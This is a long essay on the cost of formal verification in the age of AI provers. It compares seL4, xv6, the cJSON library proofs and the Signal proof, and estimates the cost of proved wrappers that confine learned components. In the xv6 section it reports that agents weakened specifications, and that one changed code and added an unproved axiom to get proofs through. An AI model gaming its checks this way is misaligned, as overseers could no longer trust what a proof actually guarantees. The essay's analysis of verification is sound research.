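The machine model limits the proofs to programs that run as a single thread on RISC-V and carry all their library code in one file. Most laptops and phones have x86 or Arm processors, and compiling a library for those produces a different program, which the theorem does not cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof about a complete Linux program on x86. He describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V.

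### What one test leaves out

A harness usually calls the library in one fixed order. Lim and colleagues show why this matters with a constructed example, a library that lets a program open a stream of data, read from it in pieces, and close it. The library should never copy more bytes than are left in the stream, but it mistakenly limits each request to the length of the whole stream.

Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read works. The second starts at position 40, where only 24 bytes remain. Since 40 is less than 64, the library copies all 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end.

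The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. At position 0, the whole length and the remaining length are equal, so the mistake does no harm. A proof that this harness never crashes on any input would therefore be correct, but any program that reads twice could still trigger the bug.

As a remedy, Lim and colleagues propose a harness that uses its input to choose a sequence of calls, so that every legal way of using the library corresponds to some input. The harness has to exclude illegal sequences, such as reading from an unopened stream, because the caller would be at fault for any resulting crash. They have written such harnesses for 29 libraries and released them as challenges for AI provers.

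They expect these to be harder to prove, because the sequence can be any length and the library keeps state between calls. In the example, the proof would need an invariant such as "the position is never greater than the length of the stream". The faulty library breaks this invariant on the second read, when the position reaches 80, so attempting the proof would expose the bug. Invariants of this kind took most of the effort on seL4, and a harness that makes a few calls in a fixed order needs fewer of them. The October proofs therefore probably cost less than it would cost to prove the same libraries safe for every caller.

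### 1,600 lines of proof for each line of C

One of the libraries is cJSON, which reads and writes a common text format for data. By the project's count, one of its entry points has 391 lines of C and about 630,000 lines of proof, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of C. The original seL4 proof had 22. The length of the cJSON proof is close to the 600,000 lines that Lim and colleagues give as typical for a proof in this project.

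Only about a tenth of the cJSON proof concerns cJSON itself. The theorem covers the whole compiled program, which also includes start-up code, parts of the standard C library and the added checks. Most of the rest of the proof presumably deals with those. The part about cJSON still comes to about 160 lines of proof per line of C, seven times seL4's ratio, for a property much weaker than functional correctness.

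One reason is that the proof is about machine code. The seL4 team reasoned about C, where adding two numbers is a single step, and left the compiled code to a separate tool. A proof about RISC-V instructions also has to follow each value as it moves between registers and memory.

The other reason is that an AI can write forty similar proofs in minutes. Writing them by hand would take a person days, so a person will look for a general lemma that covers all forty facts. An AI saves little by keeping its proofs short, and nobody needs to read them, because Rocq checks them.

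At the seL4 group's pace of about 16,000 lines per person-year, the cJSON proof would have taken 39 person-years, and nobody would spend that much labour to show that 391 lines of C don't crash. The proof-to-code ratio rose because proof lines became easy to produce, so planners can now infer almost nothing about labour from a high ratio.

### A kernel proved in 102 days

The proof of a small kernel called xv6 is more comparable to seL4's. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report that they completed it in 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework, using Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Zeldovich also worked on the library proofs.

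| Kernel | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 | 165,000 | 22 | 11, plus 9 for tools |
| Atmosphere, 2025 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 | 1,600,000 | 240 | about 0.6 |

The last figure assumes that the two researchers worked on the proof every day and that nobody else worked on it. xv6 has the highest ratio in the table and needed the least labour.

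The theorem about xv6 is in some ways stronger than the original one about seL4. It covers the compiled kernel, including the start-up code that seL4's proof leaves out, and allows for several processor cores running at once and a power failure at any moment. It also covers a few programs that run on the kernel. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a short list of errors. xv6 was also not designed with proof in mind, whereas seL4's designers made several concessions to keep the proof manageable.

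In other ways it is weaker. Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not prove that information cannot leak from one program to another, and confidentiality took the most work of seL4's security proofs. They also don't prove that the machine ever responds. A kernel that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem, so they ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does print.

One part of the theorem applies directly to confining a learned component. It guarantees that any unproved program a user runs in a sandbox cannot damage the kernel or change any file that was not already open when the program started. The program can still print anything on the screen until the machine restarts.

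The two researchers guided Claude's work on the kernel. They planned the framework in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents came to about three times the length of their paper. Both are experts in operating systems, so someone with less experience would probably need longer. But the whole project took less labour than seL4's developers needed for a single change, reply capabilities, which took a person-year of proof work.

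### Tokens and dollars

The best available rate for estimating the cost comes from the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took about 460 output tokens, or 2.3 cents, per line. Most of those tokens went into reasoning and failed attempts that don't appear in the finished proof.

At that rate, the cJSON proof would have taken about 290 million output tokens and cost $14,500. All 180 million lines of library proofs would have cost about $4 million, or $17,000 for each entry point, and the xv6 proof would have cost about $37,000. These are rough estimates, not reported costs, because the rate comes from the Fermat proof, which is mathematics written in Lean, while the other proofs concern machine code and use Rocq. The rate also excludes the text that the agents read.

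Reusing proofs could lower the cost substantially. If nine tenths of the cJSON proof concerns code that other programs also contain, Claude could in principle prove those parts once and reuse the proofs. The remaining tenth would cost about $1,450 at the same rate. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across shared code and reducing the number of tokens as future work. The saving may be smaller in practice, because a lemma proved for one program sometimes needs changes to fit another.

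The design of the agent also affects the cost. Xu, Ong and colleagues explain in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) that most agents edit a proof as a text file. If the checker reports an error on line 212, the agent has to request that part of the file, request the facts available at that point, make a change, and run the checker again. Each request sends the whole conversation to the model again, so whoever runs the agent pays repeatedly for the same text. Every edit also shifts the lines below it, so the agent has to find its place again.

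Their agent edits a tree of proof steps instead. The tree stores each step with the facts available there and what remains to be proved, so one reply contains everything the model needs. An agent from Amazon cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much on the problems that both agents solved.

Xu and colleagues also collected the costs of other proof agents:

| Agent | Task | Dollars per problem |
|---|---|---|
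| AxProverBase | Several benchmarks | 12.60 on average |
| Numina Lean Agent | Putnam, a university mathematics competition | Budget of about 50, up to 1,000 for the hardest |
| Aleph | Putnam problems | 68 on average |
| Archon | Research-level mathematics | 975 on average |

Part of the difference is in quality. AxProverBase solved 54 percent of one set of Putnam problems and Aleph solved 99.4 percent of it.

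### What an AI would charge to prove seL4

Xu and colleagues use the lowest of these prices, $12.60 per proof goal (a separate statement to prove), to estimate the cost of proving seL4 again. They count about 70,000 goals in the seL4 verification. The project's history contains about 140,000 because the team kept revising its statements. The model fees would be between $0.9 million and $1.8 million.

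The estimate assumes that an average goal in seL4 costs as much to prove as an average problem on AxProverBase's benchmarks. Many of seL4's goals are routine facts that take a few lines to prove, so the estimate may be far too high. It could also be too low, because it uses the price of an agent that fails on many problems, and the hard goals might need a more expensive agent. At Aleph's $68 per problem, the range would be $4.8 million to $9.5 million. All of these figures assume that somebody has already stated the goals.

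Pricing the proofs by the line gives a much lower estimate. The seL4 proofs now have 1.3 million lines, which would cost about $30,000 at 2.3 cents per line. An AI would probably write longer proofs than people did. At xv6's ratio of 240 lines of proof per line of code, a kernel of 10,000 lines would need 2.4 million lines of proof, which would cost about $55,000. The estimate of $0.9 million to $1.8 million is 16 to 32 times that, although both methods use 2026 prices and the same kernel.

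The xv6 project is the best reason to favour the lower figure, because it shows that agents can prove a whole kernel correct in a few months. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not report what the tokens cost. The 31 person-years that the seL4 group had spent by 2014 would cost about $4.3 million at the group's own pay rate. AI labour is probably cheaper than that, but it is hard to know by how much because the forecasts are so far apart.

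### How many of seL4's lemmas an AI can prove

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI method called AutoReal directly on seL4, giving its model theorem statements with the proofs hidden. The model proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67 percent), all taken from parts of the proof that the seL4 project designates as important. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, by GPT-4, though on a different and smaller selection of 340 theorems.

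AutoReal's model has only 7 billion adjustable numbers, small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. The researchers took existing seL4 proofs, left out those of the test theorems, and had another model explain which facts each step used and how the step changed what remained to be proved. They trained their model on about 200,000 of these explanations. The trained model wrote each proof in one go, without feedback from Isabelle. The agents that proved xv6 could check their work as they went and try again, so AutoReal's result of 51.67 percent is weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 could do.

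The score may also make proving seL4 look easier than it is, because the model received each theorem together with the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas. For example, one theorem was that every capability a certain lookup function returns has a matching entry in a table. The model only had to combine the function's definition with a lemma about going through a list one item at a time, and it was given both. The seL4 team first had to discover such lemmas and the invariants behind them.

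A success rate for single lemmas also doesn't convert directly into a saving. A final theorem depends on all its lemmas, so a proof that is 97 percent complete doesn't establish the theorem. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, an earlier project, AI models translated the 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean and proved the translations correct. They managed 97 percent without help. People then solved six extremely hard statements, and the models finished the rest. The human work took only about two person-days, but the translation would have stayed incomplete without it.

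Models may also do well on famous projects because they saw the proofs in training. seL4's proofs have been public for years. *RAIN* (2026) guards against this by using Parcas, a collection of Rocq proofs published after the models it used. A specialised agent proved more than 90 percent of the statements in Parcas, for much less money than the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Memorisation therefore cannot explain all of the recent success.

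### Security proofs for Signal

Most of the library theorems are about crashes, but AI can also prove stronger properties. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof about the encrypted messaging system Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved several security properties of Signal's standard software at the level of Arm machine code. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's keys today cannot read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

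A person guided one agent in writing the specification. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean confirmed that it matched the approved specification. Without this check, an agent could finish easily by changing the specification.

According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the proof has about 6.5 million lines. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) put it at "over three million" in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, the company's announcement of the same day. Neither publication explains the difference. The two counts may include different files, but a twofold uncertainty is another reason not to estimate costs from line counts.

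The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the processor model. These lines are more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. The processor model is reusable, so a second project on the same kind of chip should need fewer new trusted lines.

Like the library proofs, the Signal proof covers less than the software's name suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that it covers a small program for two-person conversations, not the entire Signal library. Group chats, for example, would need further proofs.

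### Verification burden in tokens

None of these projects reports what it would cost an AI to write the same software without a proof. The essay *please measure verification burden*, on the forum LessWrong, asks researchers to publish this comparison. With an AI doing both jobs, the burden is a ratio of tokens:

verification burden = tokens spent on the proof / tokens spent on the program

If an agent uses 100 tokens to write a program that meets its specification and 1,000 to prove it, the burden is 10. According to the essay, this figure would let people working on AI security compare the budgets of attackers and defenders. Unlike an attacker, a defender who must prove every program spends the extra tokens each time.

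The burden for people was about 5 on seL4 and 4.5 on Cedar's analysis tool, but it may be much higher for AI. Suppose, as a guess, that an agent could write and test cJSON's 391 lines of C with 100,000 tokens. At the Fermat rate of 460 tokens per line, the full proof would then have a burden of about 2,900, and the tenth of it that concerns cJSON itself would have a burden of 290. The program would cost $5 and the proof between $1,450 and $14,500.

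If that is even roughly right, AI has made proofs much cheaper, but the cost of ordinary code has fallen by a larger percentage. A company might then pay a larger premium for proved software, as a proportion of the code's price, than before. The absolute cost matters more than that premium for a small program that guards something valuable, and $14,500 is a low cost for such a program.

To make the figures comparable, researchers would have to agree on what to count. Tokens that a model reads usually cost less than those it writes, so dollars may be a fairer measure than total tokens. Failed attempts belong in the count, because the next project will have failures too. Tools and processor models that other projects can reuse should probably appear separately, as in seL4's accounts. The count should also include human labour. If two experts spend 102 days directing the agents, their salaries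 could easily exceed the model fees.

### What people still have to judge

People still have to decide whether a theorem is the one that was needed. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved facts about part of a compression library over 1,595 sessions. A person approved each change to a model or specification before the agents updated the proofs to match.

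The machine model needs the same attention. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official mathematical description of RISC-V, which other people had written and checked, and found a mistake in it because they tried to prove so much about the machine. A mistake that makes a proof easier is less likely to be found, since the proof still succeeds.

An AI can also write the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked a Claude model to describe one of Anthropic's own programs in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but argue that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because a proof applies only to the Lean model and specification that the AI chose. Their company sells help with formal verification,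 so they have an interest in making this argument, but the example of the stream that a program reads twice supports it.

In the cheapest projects, the specification already existed in some form, as a test for the 123 libraries and as the original text for the textbook translation. People had to design the specifications for xv6 and Signal, though AI wrote much of them. No existing test could serve as a specification of harm to a person.

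## What the cases have in common and whether their costs carry over to wrappers

| Case | Proved result | Code and specification | Labour or fees | Left opaque | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, 2009 | The C code does only what the specification allows | 7,500 lines of code, 4,900 of specification | 11 person-years, plus 9 for tools | Every program that runs on the kernel | Hardware, start-up code, compiler |
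| CompCert compiler, 2009 | A compiled program behaves as its source prescribes | About 5,900 lines of code, 4,200 of specification | 3 person-years | The search for a register assignment | Definitions of C and the processor, assembler, linker |
| Robot and car monitors | The robot misses the obstacle; the car keeps to its path and speed limits | A short formula and a motion model | 279 prover interactions for the car's safety; person-years not published | The main controller | Accurate sensors, motion that fits the model |
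| ACAS X | Instructions inside the safe region prevent near collisions | Inequalities with 6 to 16 cases | Not published | The table of scores | Exact positions and speeds, pilots who follow instructions |
| Cedar | Seven properties of the Lean model | 1,673 lines of Lean; 15,693 of Rust without a proof | 18 person-days for the largest proof | Whoever makes the request | The Rust program matches the model, requests are truthful |
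| 123 libraries | 239 test programs never crash | 391 lines of C for one cJSON test; existing tests as specifications | Roughly $17,000 per test, estimated from token prices | How the operating system responds | Processor model, a single thread |
| xv6 kernel, 2026 | The compiled kernel keeps its invariants | 6,657 lines of code; specification size not published | About 0.6 person-years, plus unpublished fees | Programs in the sandbox | Models of the processor, memory and devices |

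The guaranteed safe AI proposals have no row because nobody has yet proved one of their broader systems.

In each case, the proof holds whatever the opaque part does, so that part's complexity added nothing to the proof effort. The assumptions differ more. For the kernels they mostly concern hardware, while for ACAS X they include how pilots behave. The monitors for vehicles and aircraft most resemble a wrapper around a learned component, but they also have the poorest records of how much labour the proofs took.

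Anyone who uses these records to price a new wrapper relies on five claims:

1. The measured projects are typical.
2. A wrapper's specification is the same kind of thing as a kernel's or a compiler's.
3. Cost grows with size in a known way.
4. People will go on producing proofs as they did before.
5. Most of the cost lies in proving the code, and little in stating what is safe or modelling the surroundings.

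### Finished projects, built for proof

Lists of famous proofs, such as the one in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), leave out abandoned work, so their averages are too low. Klein and colleagues also warn that novel projects are the most likely to be underestimated, and a proved wrapper around a capable AI agent would be novel.

Experts also designed seL4 and CompCert to be provable. This is a serious objection to applying their costs to ordinary software, but a weaker one for wrappers, because a wrapper's builders can design it for proof too. They can write it in a language that makes proof easier, keep little state between requests, and choose a crude fallback. The xv6 proof suggests that such concessions are becoming less necessary.

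Somebody still has to know which designs are convenient for proof. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a formal model can be correct and yet very hard to prove anything about. For example, an argument may be easy to carry out in a proof assistant when it works through a list from the front but hard when it starts from the back. A wrapper drafted by an AI could pass every test and still be very hard to prove anything about.

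The costs of the old projects therefore seem a fair guide for small programs that their developers intend to prove, but they are probably underestimates.

### What the specification refers to

A wrapper may need a much shorter specification than a kernel. Klein and colleagues note that properties such as integrity have smaller and more standardised descriptions than a kernel's full behaviour. For example, the property that the learned component cannot write to the monitor's memory is the same for every wrapper, so developers could specify it once and reuse the specification.

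But what a statement refers to matters more than its length. The seL4 specification refers to things its designers invented, and CompCert's relates two programs, whereas a wrapper's specification may have to refer to a pedestrian or a patient.

Deciding what to prove can be difficult even when everything is inside the computer. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before proving anything, its developers must decide whether they care about memory errors, the order of the items or something else, and whether the queue may run out of memory. If a wrapper kept proposed payments in such a queue, a proof that the queue never crashes would not rule out losing one payment and making another twice.

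The comparison with a kernel works well for wrappers that enforce isolation or check permissions. For vehicles, it works for the monitor's code but not for the model of motion. It mostly fails for wrappers meant to prevent harm to people.

### Extrapolating up and down from seL4

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses seL4 to estimate the cost of proving larger programs. If a project of *L* lines took *P* person-years, and effort grows with the square of code size, a program of *n* lines takes

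*P* × (*n*/*L*)² person-years.

If proof effort grows with the square of code size and 10,000 lines take 20 person-years, 100,000 lines would take 2,000. Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years even if 10,000 lines took only 8. By the essay's own account, this estimate rests on one project and leaves out the work of writing specifications.

It also predicts that AI will most plausibly make the work 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years. For xv6's 6,657 lines, the formula gives 8.9 person-years without AI. The work actually took about 0.6 person-years, roughly a fifteenth of that, so the prediction was too cautious for this project, if model fees are left out. One result is not enough to tell whether the formula was right and AI made the work fifteen times faster, or the formula was wrong and the speed-up was different.

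The square rule fits the way people check every invariant against every operation, but forecasts based on seL4 were off by up to a factor of seven for other systems, whether they used the square rule or simple proportion. Klein and colleagues hope for a reliable formula only where the mathematics is not deep and records of similar programs exist, and there are few such records for wrappers.

The square rule gives higher estimates than proportional scaling for programs larger than seL4, but lower ones for smaller programs. It predicts a hundredfold cost for a program ten times the size of seL4. For a wrapper a tenth of the size, it predicts a hundredth of the cost instead of a tenth, so it is the more optimistic assumption for wrappers.

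### Proofs that people no longer write

People no longer produce proofs as they did before. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change the economics of verification because a model's invalid proofs do no harm if a checker rejects them and makes the model try again. The falling cost of proofs in 2026 supports this prediction.

Maintaining proofs has become easier too. Changing one line of xv6 can move instructions and addresses throughout the compiled kernel, which breaks proofs everywhere. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would be willing to repair them after every change. An agent repaired the proofs within several hours each time.

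Agents were much worse at deciding how to set up a problem. When the researchers asked one to prove that the kernel stays safe whatever a user's program does, it started listing every instruction the program might execute and everything its memory might contain. The researchers let such attempts run for several days before stopping them, and needed three tries to reach a workable version of the theorem. A wrapper needs this kind of theorem to confine a learned component, so planners should not assume that the agents could have reached a workable version without help.

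Kleppmann's argument also has a gap, because a checker that rejects invalid proofs can still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. One xv6 function had a bug that an agent didn't notice while trying to prove the function correct. The bug led the agent to change the function's code and add an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. Early in the project, agents also weakened specifications to make their proofs easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced the problem by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, which made it clear what an agent was allowed to change.

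Old labour rates therefore poorly predict the cost of AI-written proofs. They still give a rough ceiling, because a team that cannot get an AI to write the proofs can hire people instead.

### The work outside the proof

seL4's accounts list half a person-year for writing the specifications and 11 for the proof, which suggests that specification was a small part of the effort. Tolmach and Klaus write that seL4 needed years of expert work on specification. The disagreement is partly about how the work is categorized. The accounts list the kernel's design separately, and the team found about 150 mistakes in the specifications during the project, so some of the 11 person-years went into getting the specifications right.

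Even if the half person-year for specification is accurate, specification's share of the work grows as proofs take less effort. If AI cut the proof work to a twentieth, or 0.55 person-years, and specification took as long as before, specification would be almost half of the total instead of about 4 percent. The more AI helps with proving, the less accurate it is to say that most of the work lies in the proof.

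AI can write specifications too, but not yet reliably. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude essentially reproduced a model from the research paper behind Etcd's method. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent for correct grammar but about 46 percent for agreement with the real program.

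A mistake can also make a false statement provable. In another of their examples, a model had to formalise the incorrect claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formalised claim has no counterexample, and a checker will accept a proof of it.

Experts can miss this kind of error in their own projects. Near the end of the xv6 work, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that every part was complete. It replied that the theorem about surviving a power failure was empty, because the theorem assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh disk. The project's notes already mentioned this in a long list that the researchers had not read in full.

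Testing can catch many of these errors if there is something to compare the specification with. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) writes that formal models of commercial software have usually cost more to write and maintain than they return. He studies a cheaper method that grades a specification of a restaurant's payment system against records of the running system. Anthropic's October project used a similar check on a program that runs code written in part of the Python language, called an interpreter. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the new interpreter and the standard one agreed on 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

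Developers can test a model of a car in the same way, against recordings of real drives. No existing system correctly determines whether a piece of advice will harm someone, so developers have nothing comparable to test a specification of harm against. For a wrapper meant to prevent such harm, specifying what is safe and modelling people would probably cost far more than the proof.

### An estimate for 1,000 lines of specification

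Suppose a company has written a 1,000-line specification for a wrapper that checks permissions. seL4's figures give 34,000 lines of proof if proof length grows in proportion to specification length, and 7,000 if it grows with the square. To see how much these estimates depend on seL4, we can calibrate the same two rules on each of the other five systems in Microkerneldude's table. The results are in thousands of lines of proof.

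| System used for calibration | Forecast in proportion | Forecast by the square |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 34 | 7 |
| CertiKOS | 68 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 14 | 8 |
| Ironclad | 9 | 3 |
| XXX (unnamed) | 8 | 14 |
| YYY (unnamed) | 5 | 2 |

The forecasts run from roughly 2,000 to 70,000 lines of proof. Two projects outside the table fall within this range. CompCert needed about 7,600 lines of proof per thousand lines of specification. Cedar needed about 3,400 per thousand lines of its Lean model, which serves as much of its specification. Cedar is the only permission check among the eight, so the lower half of the range seems more likely for this wrapper.

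Staples and colleagues found that effort grows in proportion to lines of proof, so we can convert the forecasts at seL4's rate of about 15,000 lines per person-year:

| Forecast | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2,000 | 0.13 (about seven weeks) |
| seL4, by the square | 7,000 | 0.5 |
| seL4, in proportion | 34,000 | 2.3 |
| Highest | 70,000 | 4.7 |

This rate comes from work with proof assistants, but half of the systems in the first table used solvers. The conversion may still be reasonable for those systems, since the Atmosphere team wrote about 13,000 lines per person-year with a solver.

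At the seL4 group's pay, the work would cost between $19,000 and $650,000. An AI would probably write more lines. If it wrote eleven times as many, the factor by which the proof-to-code ratios of xv6 and seL4 differ, and each line cost as much as in the Fermat proof, the output fees would be $500 to $18,000. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls the price of that proof an illustration rather than a cost, because Anthropic used an internal model and pays less than its own list price. The fees estimated here should also be read as an illustration.

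The range covers only the proof. It excludes writing the specification and checking whether it describes what the company wants. It also excludes building new tools, which took 9 person-years for seL4, nearly twice the highest forecast. For a moving machine, the company would also have to model the motion and test the sensors. Later changes would add more effort, especially changes to the specification, which were the slowest part of the xv6 work even with AI. The estimate also assumes that 1,000 lines are enough, which depends on what the wrapper has to prevent.

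### Short rules, permissive rules and useful guarantees

The people who write a wrapper's rule usually want it to be short enough to check, to let the learned component do useful work, and to guarantee something that matters. It is easy to write a rule that meets any two of these goals, but harder to write one that meets all three.

| What the rule controls | Short, with a strong guarantee, but blocks the work | Short and permissive, but guarantees little | Permissive, with a strong guarantee, but long or impossible to write |
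|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions: an assistant that makes payments | Make no payments | Pay at most $100 at a time | Pay only the person the user meant |
| Motion: a car | Stay parked | Never exceed the speed limit | Never cause a collision, and brake only when necessary |
| Consequences: a medical chatbot | Never answer a medical question | Never recommend more than the maximum dose | Never give an answer that harms the patient |

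Permission rules can often get close to all three. A company can limit payments to approved accounts, and adding an account lengthens the list but not the rule. The proof doesn't change either, because Cedar's theorems hold for any set of policies. The assistant may still choose the wrong approved account, but a low payment limit can make such mistakes affordable.

When a safety rule concerns motion, developers can make it more permissive if they write a longer proof, as the ACAS X researchers did. This works because the extra cases in the proof still concern heights, speeds and times, which the aircraft can measure. Road traffic would need many more cases, and some would depend on what other drivers intend.

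Adding detail to a rule about consequences may not make it much better at achieving its purpose. A rule against harmful medical advice could add exceptions for allergies, pregnancy and other medicines, and each would prevent some harm. But the patient might misunderstand a correct answer or leave out a symptom, and no list of medical facts covers that. The developers would need a model of the patient, which might be larger than the chatbot's wrapper and much harder to test.

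Changing the surroundings sometimes takes less work than changing the rule. If a fence keeps people away from a warehouse robot, the robot can work freely under the rule "stay inside the fence", which protects everyone outside. Some of the work then moves from the proof to the fence, much as a menu of payees moves work to the user. Advice is hard to contain this way because it is supposed to influence what people do.

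A wrapper that enforces permissions can therefore stay small, as can one that limits simple motion if its users accept cautious behavior. If a wrapper must limit broad consequences, the program that checks each action can still be small, but the specification and the world model can't.

A small wrapper also depends on whatever software runs beneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tested a proved compression program with random inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover. Every compiled Lean program uses this runtime, so even a short wrapper written in Lean would have the same weakness.

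### Which limits survive

The measured costs don't set a lower limit on the cost of proving any kind of wrapper. The xv6 proof took about a twentieth of the labour that went into proving seL4, and nothing suggests that this is the least labour such a proof can take. The old figures therefore don't support the claim that proved wrappers will always be too expensive.

Isolation comes closest to having a true upper limit. A team that can use seL4 as it is, on a processor that the proofs cover, needs no new kernel proof. If the team changes the kernel or needs a property that nobody has proved, it has only a fairly well-informed estimate.

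For permission checks, the records support a wide estimate, such as the seven weeks to five person-years above. Even five person-years would be affordable for a wrapper that protects a bank or a power grid. The estimate covers the program that applies the policies, and each company still has to pay for writing good policies and connecting its own tools correctly.

For monitors of motion, the records give a rough idea of the cost of proving the monitor once a suitable model exists. They don't bound the cost of obtaining that model, because the seL4 and CompCert teams did no comparable work. A robot in front of one obstacle needs very little measurement, while a car in city traffic may need years of it.

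For broad consequences, such as harm to a patient or to society, none of the three kinds of limit holds. Developers can still estimate the cost of proving a narrow substitute, such as a check against a list of banned DNA sequences, much as they would for a permission check. That estimate covers the check itself, but not the work of showing that the list contains every dangerous sequence.
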